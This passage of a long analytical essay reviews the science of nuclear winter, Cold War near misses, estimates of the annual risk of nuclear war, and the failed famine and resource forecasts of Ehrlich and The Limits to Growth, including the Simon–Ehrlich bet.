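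Each step in predicting a famine after a nuclear war adds uncertainty. Researchers have to estimate how many cities would burn, how much fuel they contain, how much of it would turn to soot and how high the soot would rise before they can estimate the effect on the climate. Nobody can run the experiment, and only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first widely known estimate of how nuclear war could cool the climate in *Science* in December 1983. Their study is known as TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames. Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that as little as 100 megatons dropped on city centers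 might cause months of freezing weather on land.

In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that after a large war between the superpowers, "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded." This conclusion made the subject famous. It is much weaker than a prediction of extinction, although readers could easily mistake it for one.

The TTAPS climate model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land, so it left out the heat that oceans store and winds carry inland. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included some of these effects. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported summer cooling of roughly ten degrees Celsius instead of thirty or more, and much weaker effects if the war came in winter. They judged that the apocalyptic conclusions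 of 1983 now had "a vanishingly low level of probability."

Thompson and Schneider's result became known as "nuclear autumn," which makes it sound milder than it was. Rice can fail after a few cold nights at the wrong time, and a drop of ten degrees in July would ruin much of the northern harvest. They gave reasons to doubt that a nuclear war would cause extinction, but not that it would cause mass famine, and they thought its effects on food could threaten people far from the fighting.

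In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia, but it mostly stayed within a few kilometers of the ground, and the severe effects were local. Sagan could evidently overestimate how far smoke rises, but the fires were an imperfect test of nuclear winter because scattered oil wells don't produce the updraft of a burning city. Smoke from wildfires in British Columbia in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, and over the next two months sunlight lifted it from about 12 to 23 kilometers. This confirmed that soot can rise in the way the theory requires.

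### The dispute over soot

Interest revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others ran modern climate models. They calculated that a small war between India and Pakistan, in which each side exploded fifty bombs about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (15 kilotons), would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Most of the later argument has been about this scenario.

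Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tested this figure in 2018 by simulating the fires themselves. They estimated that the hundred fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, fairly close to the earlier figure, but that the vast majority would stay below about 12 kilometers, where rain soon washes it out. When they put five million tonnes high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave much the same cooling as Robock's. When they used the heights from their own fire simulation, they found no nuclear winter. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about how high the fires would lift the soot.

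Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that Reisner's group had modeled a thinly built suburb of Atlanta, with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after forty minutes, although a firestorm can burn for hours. Reisner's group defended its result. In 2020 researchers at Livermore, led by Benjamin Wagman, found that fires with plenty of fuel that burned for hours sent smoke high enough to cool the planet, while fires with less fuel did not. The amount of flammable material in real cities is therefore central to the dispute, but nobody has measured it well.

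The largest estimates of famine come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They assumed six different amounts of soot and used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people each country could still feed. Three of the six cases show the range of results.

| War | Soot | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
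| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, the world's production of food calories falls by about 90% within three or four years. The figure of more than five billion deaths, widely reported in newspapers, applies only to this case. It assumes that countries stop trading food and that everyone who cannot be fed at a survival level dies. People might do better by rationing, trading and turning to foods that need less sunlight, such as seaweed, or worse if governments collapse and fuel and fertilizer run out. Xia's group started with soot already in the stratosphere, so they could not test Reisner's objection.

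The US National Academies reviewed the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2025, at the request of Congress. Their committee considered wars of different sizes and traced the effects from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to crops and societies. It did not give a single figure for soot or deaths. It found large gaps in knowledge at nearly every step, especially about what burns in a city and how high the smoke rises, and recommended that researchers run their models on shared scenarios to find out why the results differ. The review does not settle whether nuclear war would cause famine, as one side of the dispute expects, or a few cool years, as the other does.

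### Extinction or global catastrophe

None of these studies predicts extinction. In the worst case that Xia's group considered, war and hunger kill more than 80% of humanity, and roughly a billion people survive. That would be the greatest disaster in human history, but it is well short of even the war that kills 99% of people in Parfit's comparison.

Geography would also improve humanity's chances of survival. The cold would be worst in the interiors of North America and Eurasia, while the oceans would moderate it in much of the Southern Hemisphere. Xia's group found that Australia could still feed its people in the worst scenario it modeled, and New Zealand's prospects are also comparatively good. To kill everyone, a nuclear winter would have to be much worse than in the models, or something else would have to kill the people in places that escaped famine.

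In a 2012 interview, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on the 150-million-tonne case, put the chance that such a war would lead to human extinction at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. This is an expert's guess, open to the same doubts as Compton's, and it applies only if such a war happens. But Oman takes nuclear winter seriously and had no obvious reason to play it down.

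A stronger case for existential risk is that the survivors might never rebuild. Ord's low estimate of one in a thousand for the next century includes this possibility, because he counts the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe. Climate and crop models can estimate how much wheat Australia would grow in the third year after a war, but they are little help in predicting whether a billion survivors could restore an industrial civilization. That depends on politics, knowledge and machinery that no one has modeled.

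## How likely nuclear war has been since 1945

Climate and crop models describe what a nuclear war would do, but whether people in the Cold War were right to fear one also depends on how likely it was. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so historians and risk analysts study near misses, which are incidents said to have come close to causing one. It is not always clear how close they came. Of the three best-known cases, one looks more dangerous today than it did to the people in charge, and historians still disagree about whether another was dangerous at all.

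### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by an invasion. He settled on a naval blockade, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

The day before had been the worst of the crisis. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes three incidents that day, any of which might have led to war. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, and that someone calmed him down. This account became public only in 2002 and rests on that crew member's word alone.

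Meanwhile an American U-2 spy plane lost its way over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual ones. The Soviet and American fighters never met. About an hour after the first U-2 got lost, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy changed his mind.

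The US government also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. When this came out in 1992, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said the troops would almost certainly have used them against invading forces.

Kennedy and his advisers disagreed widely about the odds. According to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even." McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled thinking there was no real risk of one. Part of the gap arises because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, which might have stayed conventional, while Bundy and Dillon were judging the risk of a nuclear exchange. Their judgments during the crisis took no account of the torpedoes or the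 battlefield weapons, so an estimate that starts from Bundy's figure today should end up higher.

It is hard to say how far to raise the estimate. Hellman thinks it is not unreasonable to put the chance that the submarine would fire at around 25%, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. That is a guess based on two people. A nuclear torpedo would have destroyed American ships at sea, and Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond.

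### The alarms of 1983

Relations between the superpowers were bad again by the autumn of 1983. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. On September 26 a Soviet satellite warning system, only a year old, reported that American missiles were on their way. It gave at most 25 minutes' warning. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was false.

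In the usual version of the story, told in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov prevented a panicked retaliation by breaking the rules and not telling his superiors about the alarm. According to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Petrov dismissed the alarm immediately, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion straightaway. If Miles is right, the risk of war was lower, because the officers above Petrov were also ready to distrust the faulty satellite, and several people would have had to make the same mistake, not just Petrov.

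False alarms were common on the American side too. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that between 43 and 255 alarms a year led officers to hold a first conference from 1977 to 1983. At most two a year went on to the second stage, and there is no known case of one reaching the third, at which officers brief the president. Causes of false alarms have included a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

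Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later claimed that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. If Soviet leaders believed that, they had a reason to strike first.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, called that judgment overconfident after studying hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. Its report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, won its release. According to Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and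 For Real*, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights during the exercise and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. They also grounded all other aircraft from November 4 to 10, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat.

The board concluded that Washington may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." It partly credited the outcome to Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe who saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of his own forces.

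Miles argues that there was no such scare. The board had relied on Western records and officials, so he went to the archives of former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, including the nuclear part, and their spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer. The Soviet Politburo, which would have had to take part in any decision to strike first, spent its next meeting on domestic business, although it had called an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner.

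The timing of the alert is also evidence against a Soviet scare. Miles says it ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. The board says aircraft stayed grounded for a day longer. Miles traces most of the evidence for a Soviet panic to Gordievsky, who said he had seen an urgent telegram from Moscow, but nobody has found it in the archives.

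This is a strong case about the Soviet leaders but a weaker one about their armed forces. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked. In February 2021, after Miles's article appeared, State Department historians released a memorandum by Perroots. According to the memorandum, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Miles restated his view a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

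Both findings could be true, since commanders can arm aircraft as a precaution while the Politburo discusses the economy. In that case the main danger was that Perroots would respond to the Soviet alert with one of his own, and that each side would then react to the other. Perroots asked in his memorandum what might have happened if he had raised the alert.

The 1984 intelligence estimate supported giving Able Archer little weight in judging the risk of nuclear war. The board's report supported giving it considerable weight, and Miles's article supported reducing that weight. The archives made the risk over Cuba look larger. These judgments will probably change again, because the records are incomplete and not always secure. The National Security Archive (2025), citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the State Department had deleted Able Archer documents from its official history, and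 the Archive published copies of them.

### The estimates

Hellman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Stanford, uses a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident that has never happened into steps, some of which have happened. His example is the Concorde. Its tires failed ten to a hundred times as often as those on ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Until July 2000 no Concorde had had a fatal crash, so anyone who counted only crashes would have missed this warning and thought it the safest airliner in the world. The crash that month began with a burst tire and a ruptured tank.

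In 2008 Hellman applied this method to a single route to nuclear war, a crisis involving Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists the steps. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. He estimated that a third of these would lead to a major crisis, and that 10 to 50% of major crises would lead someone to use a nuclear weapon. He put the chance that this would grow into full-scale war at 10 to 50% as well:

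6% × 1/3 × (10 to 50%) × (10 to 50%) = 0.02 to 0.5% a year

Hellman called this a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. But the last two figures have little support. In his later chapter he puts the low end of the third step at 1% instead of 10%, which would divide the bottom of the range by ten.

His later estimate, from 2021, is simpler and covers all routes to nuclear war. He counts from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. A rate of 10% a year is too high, because the world would then have had only about a one in a thousand chance of getting through the next 66 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because at that rate the world could go about a thousand years before nuclear war became likely. He would expect fifteen crises like Cuba in that time, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves about 1% a year, by which he means anything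 from a third of a percent to 3%.

The weak point in this argument is the risk that each crisis ends in nuclear war, so Hellman's estimate depends largely on a judgment of how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds give a nuclear war risk of 0.5 to 0.8% a year, close to Hellman's figure. Bundy's odds give about 0.015% a year, and only a 14% chance that even one of fifteen such crises would end in nuclear war. If Cuba-like crises are the main danger, Hellman's lower limit holds only if each has at least about a 7% chance of ending in nuclear war.

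Barrett and colleagues modeled a narrower event, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their fault tree is a diagram of everything that would have to go wrong at once. Suppose that false alarms of type *i* arrive at a rate of *x<sub>i</sub>* a year, and that each leads to war only if every safeguard against it fails, with probabilities *p<sub>i1</sub>*, *p<sub>i2</sub>* and so on. The rate of war by mistake is then the sum over all types of alarm:

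rate = Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i1</sub>* × *p<sub>i2</sub>* × …

They had data on the alarms but almost none on the chance that a leader would launch. They knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, in 1995, when Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket and President Yeltsin held back. For steps like this that had never failed, they began by treating every probability of failure from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the known cases. After one case in which the leader held back, this method gives an average estimate of one in three that the next leader will launch. That seems far too high for a decision to start a nuclear war based on a warning screen, but one case can't rule it out.

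Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average risk was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%. They advise giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

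A third method is to ask people to estimate the risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk.

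| Estimate | Event | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through a crisis over Cuba | 0.02 to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war by any route | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian war through a false alarm | Median 0.9% |
| Experts, 2024 | Ten million or more deaths | About 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Ten million or more deaths | About 0.05% |

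The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Williams and colleagues also list a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median chance of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. A single terrorist bomb would have counted, and most of those experts expected terrorists to be responsible. No attack came, but a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of that outcome. The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in 2024 is harder to explain, since both groups answered the same question. Superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on events that happen often enough to score, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars.

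The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) compared forecasters' and experts' views on nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. These are the last two steps in Hellman's 2008 calculation, and the ones with the least evidence.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

If the hazard rate, the probability of nuclear war per year, has been a constant *h* since 1945, then the chance of at least one war by 2026 was

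1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>81</sup>

At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 comes to 56%, and at 0.1% to about 8%. It reaches 50% at about 0.85% a year. Hellman's figure of 1% therefore doesn't make the absence of nuclear war very surprising, since it implies a 44% chance of avoiding one.

The 81 years without nuclear war set only a loose upper limit on its annual rate. At 3.7% a year, the chance of getting through all 81 years would be just under 5%, so 3.7% is roughly the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of years gives this limit quickly.) The record sets no lower limit, since a rate of zero would fit it perfectly. It also does little to separate the estimates people defend. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% at a rate of 0.1% and 44% at 1%, so the record favors the lower rate by only about two to one. The record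 may also look more reassuring than it should because only survivors can observe it, which is known as an observer selection effect.

People who warned that nuclear war was inevitable and near were wrong. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. If the risk of nuclear war had been even 10% a year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about one in 5,000. But people who called nuclear war a serious danger may well have been right. Even the superforecasters' rate of 0.05% a year, applied to the whole period, gives a 4% chance of a war that kills ten million people or more, a risk few people would accept if they had a choice.

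This makes the Cold War a poor example for the track-record argument, because the predictions that most clearly failed were those made with certainty. It doesn't settle the baseline argument either. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war adds a great deal to the baseline risk of global catastrophe, while a 0.05% chance adds a twentieth as much, and we can't tell from the years since 1945 which figure is right.

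A constant rate is also a simplification. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Today's risk could be above or below the average. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time and that Washington had wanted a better deal that included China. Talks on a replacement still had not begun in late September, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks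 Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. The meeting probably would not have changed the 2024 forecasters' estimates, since the median participant thought that summits between adversaries made no difference to the risk. The more worried participants often mentioned the weakening of arms control, more than a year before New START expired.

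### Luck or caution

After the Cuban missile crisis, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson credited the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck." Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found evidence of similar luck in the records of American nuclear forces. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a night during the crisis when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive out to stop them from taking off.

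Scott Sagan argued that accidents of this kind are normal in a system so complicated, and that safety devices, such as the alarm in Duluth, can make them worse by adding new ways to fail. He also found that military organizations learned less from their mistakes than they should have, partly because they had reasons to hide them. Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, goes further, arguing that control over nuclear weapons has sometimes failed outright without disaster following, so historians are wrong to credit good management or deterrence for every escape. Since governments keep such failures secret, he expects the known cases to understate the problem.

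Mueller, who counts nuclear war among the failed predictions in his 2026 essay, argued the opposite in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He thinks the danger was always much smaller than people believed. The leaders of both superpowers remembered the Second World War and did not want another, with or without nuclear weapons, and neither side had a goal worth fighting one for. A false alarm or a stray explosion would not have changed what they wanted. On this view the near misses are reassuring, because each time someone found a reason to stop.

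Those who credit luck can reply that cautious leaders only prevent the wars they get to decide about. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what the submarine captain was doing. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would have used a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't show that one torpedo would have led to a world war. Mueller's side has the better evidence on escalation, since Kennedy had planned to retaliate if a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, but chose not to when it happened. He might have acted differently after losing a ship and its crew to a nuclear weapon.

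The two sides disagree most about whether the first use of a nuclear weapon would lead to full-scale war. Nobody has used one against a country that could reply in kind, and war games are about the closest substitute for that experience. Hellman quotes John Hyten, the general in charge of American nuclear forces, who said of one game in 2018 that it ended badly, "meaning it ends with global nuclear war." But the players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than a president would be.

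Even if Mueller is right that caution kept the peace, the fear of nuclear war may be one reason leaders were cautious. Miles, who thinks Able Archer was harmless, writes that policymakers around the world knew a nuclear war would bring only disaster, and calls this understanding "a crucial force for its prevention." Mueller could answer that the memory of the Second World War would have kept leaders cautious even without the bomb. That may be true of leaders who lived through the war, but they have since died, and their successors have only warnings about nuclear war to make them cautious.

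## The famine and scarcity forecasts of 1968 to 1972

Skeptics of AI doom cite a failed prediction about food more often than any other. In September 2026, days after Coxon's warning, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared it to the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. Ehrlich gave a date and a death toll, so his forecast could be proved wrong, whereas someone who warned of nuclear war can always say that it may still come.

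Paul Ehrlich specialized in butterflies and was almost unknown to the public until he published *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife, Anne. It sold about three million copies. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, he appeared more than twenty times on *The Tonight Show*.

### What Ehrlich forecast

"The battle to feed all of humanity is over," Ehrlich began. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

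He stated mass starvation as a fact but was less definite about how it would happen, and he offered three scenarios that he called "possibilities, not predictions." In one, famine in China helps to widen a war in Southeast Asia, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a nuclear war in 1980 leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve before rich countries start a rescue program in 1985. He challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

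In the 1971 revised edition, Ehrlich moved the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s." He also wrote that at least ten million people would starve each year in the 1970s, a tenth or less of the rate he had given in 1970.

He had some evidence. The world's population was doubling every 35 years or so, and faster in poor countries. After bad harvests in 1965 and 1966, there was 2% less food per person, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. But harvests had nearly recovered by 1967, which Ehrlich put down mostly to good weather. He was extrapolating from two bad years, though many other people were doing the same. William and Paul Paddock had already published a book called *Famine—1975!*

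### Why the famine did not come

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere probably killed a few million people in the 1970s, compared with the hundreds of millions Ehrlich expected. The world's death rate fell. The growth rates below come from an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, and the other figures are rounded from United Nations data.

| | 1968 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
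| World population | 3.5 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Population growth per year | 2.09% | 1.09% |
| Children per woman | About 5 | 2.4 |
| Deaths per thousand people per year | 12 to 13 | 7 to 8 |
| Food supply per person per day | About 2,300 calories | About 2,900 calories |

In 2010 the UN still counted 925 million hungry people, but the undernourished share had fallen from 33% to about 16% since Ehrlich's book came out, according to another version of the article on *The Population Bomb*.

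Better crops arrived before the predicted famines were due. Traditional wheat grows tall, and if farmers give it a lot of fertilizer, the heavy ears pull the stalks over and the grain rots. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed wheat with short, stiff stems that stayed upright when heavily fertilized and put more of its growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

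Ehrlich knew about these varieties. He wrote in 1971 that even the people most involved thought the varieties could "at the very best buy us only a decade or two." His view was close to Borlaug's. Accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, Borlaug said the new crops could feed the world for about three decades, and that population growth had to slow in the meantime.

Ehrlich's larger mistake was failing to foresee that population growth would slow. He wrote that family planning didn't work and that poor countries showed no sign of the fall in birth rates that had come with industry in Europe. But the world's population growth was close to its peak when his book appeared. Over the next decades, as more children survived, more girls went to school, families moved to cities and contraception became easier to get, couples chose to have fewer children. Governments in Singapore, South Korea and much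 of Europe now worry about too few births, as Moss (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*.

Politics also affected whether famines occurred, though Ehrlich had treated famine as a matter of population and food supply. The economist Amartya Sen observed that India often had famines under British rule but has had none as a democracy, and argued that a free press and elections force governments to act. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the state employed millions of people on public works so that they could buy food.

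The Ehrlichs later conceded that their scenarios "were way off, especially in their timing," and said they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. Timing is a weak excuse, since Ehrlich had called for drastic action because he thought there was no time left.

### A computer model of the world

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a different kind of work from Ehrlich's book, though the two usually appear together in lists of failed predictions. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years," and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry. They also thought people could avoid this, and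 that starting sooner would improve their chances.

Their model tracked population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and nonrenewable resources such as oil and metals. For each year, the computer added births to the population and subtracted deaths, then added investment to industrial capital and subtracted what had worn out. It used the results to calculate the next year's figures.

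Some of the links in *The Limits to Growth* form reinforcing loops. Factories produce goods, including new factories, which produce still more goods. Other links form balancing loops. If population grows faster than food, there is less food per person, so more people die and population falls. Many effects are delayed, so population and industry can grow past the level the planet can support before the balancing loops take effect. This is usually called overshoot.

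The authors also wanted readers to see how quickly growing demand eats into a fixed stock. Suppose known reserves of a metal would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year. Then they last only

*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

years. Known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and five times as much chromium would add only another 59.

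| Resource | Years left at 1970 use | With growing use | With growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |

The middle column illustrates what would happen if nobody found any more reserves, though critics often take it as a prediction that oil would run out in 1992. *The Limits to Growth* included the last column to allow for expected discoveries. Even that column's figure for oil turned out too low. The world has since burned more than twice the reserves known in 1970, and known reserves are larger now than they were then.

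*The Limits to Growth* (1972) reports many runs of a computer model under different assumptions. In the standard run, which assumed no major change in policy, industry had to put more and more capital into extracting resources. Eventually it could not replace its worn-out machines, and output, food and then population fell during the 21st century. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. With unlimited resources and strict pollution controls, food ran short. Collapse was avoidable in runs where people deliberately stopped the growth of population and capital, but not if they waited until 2000.

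*The Limits to Growth* called its model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished," but said better versions were unlikely to change its broad conclusions much. Economists thought the simplifications determined the result. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, objected in 1973 that the model had no prices. When copper gets expensive, mining companies look for more of it and dig poorer ore, scrap dealers recycle it, and telephone companies switch to glass fiber. Demand in the model also grew exponentially, while most improvements in technology came as single jumps, so demand was bound to outpace them. In the same year, researchers at the University of Sussex let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a percent or two every year, and found that they could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

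That was a good criticism of the model, but nobody has shown that technology will always improve fast enough. Palladium treats the book as a failed prophecy because food, metals and fuels are more abundant than in 1972 and the cities and rivers of rich countries are cleaner. But the book's hundred-year forecast runs until 2072. The rivers are also cleaner partly because of laws passed in the 1970s, and the book had recommended pollution control.

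Some researchers think the model has done well. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared it with thirty years of data in 2008 and found that the world had stayed close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington, a sustainability analyst, repeated the comparison in 2021. The data best fitted the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which has only a moderate decline.

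Most of the runs look alike until about 2020. Population, food and industry grow in all of them, as they would in a forecast of endless growth, so that growth is weak evidence for a model that predicts a later collapse. Herrington's data couldn't even distinguish the run that collapses from the one that mostly doesn't. The next two or three decades will be a much better test.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

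The economist Julian Simon disagreed with Ehrlich and the Club of Rome. He argued that population growth would make raw materials cheaper over the long run, because there would be more people to find substitutes. In 1980 he offered to bet on this and let his opponents choose the materials.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. As Voronoi explains, they put $200 on each metal, $1,000 in all, and compared prices in September 1980 with prices in September 1990, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities of metal cost more in 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Simon took the larger risk, because prices can more than double but can't fall below zero.

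During those ten years the world added more than 800 million people, and all five metals got cheaper. Average annual prices fell by more than 60% for tin and tungsten, about 20% for copper, and only slightly for nickel and chromium. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93* gives the same figure.

Simon was right about substitution but lucky with the dates of the bet. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks. The price of tin crashed in 1985, when a group of governments that had been supporting it ran out of money. Katherine Kiel and two fellow economists found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011, after years of heavy buying by China.

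So the bet is weak evidence for either man's theory. A better argument for Simon is that the world now mines more than three times as much copper a year as in 1970 and still hasn't run short, while a better one for Ehrlich is that the price of tin is a poor measure of the state of the planet. In 1995 Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, one of the scientists behind "nuclear autumn," offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Ehrlich would have won on temperature, but Simon refused, saying he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare.

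### The cost of acting on the alarm

Ehrlich called his last chapter "What If I'm Wrong?" and answered with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. Ehrlich wrote that "we will save the world" if he was right, and that people would still be better fed, better housed and happier if he was wrong.

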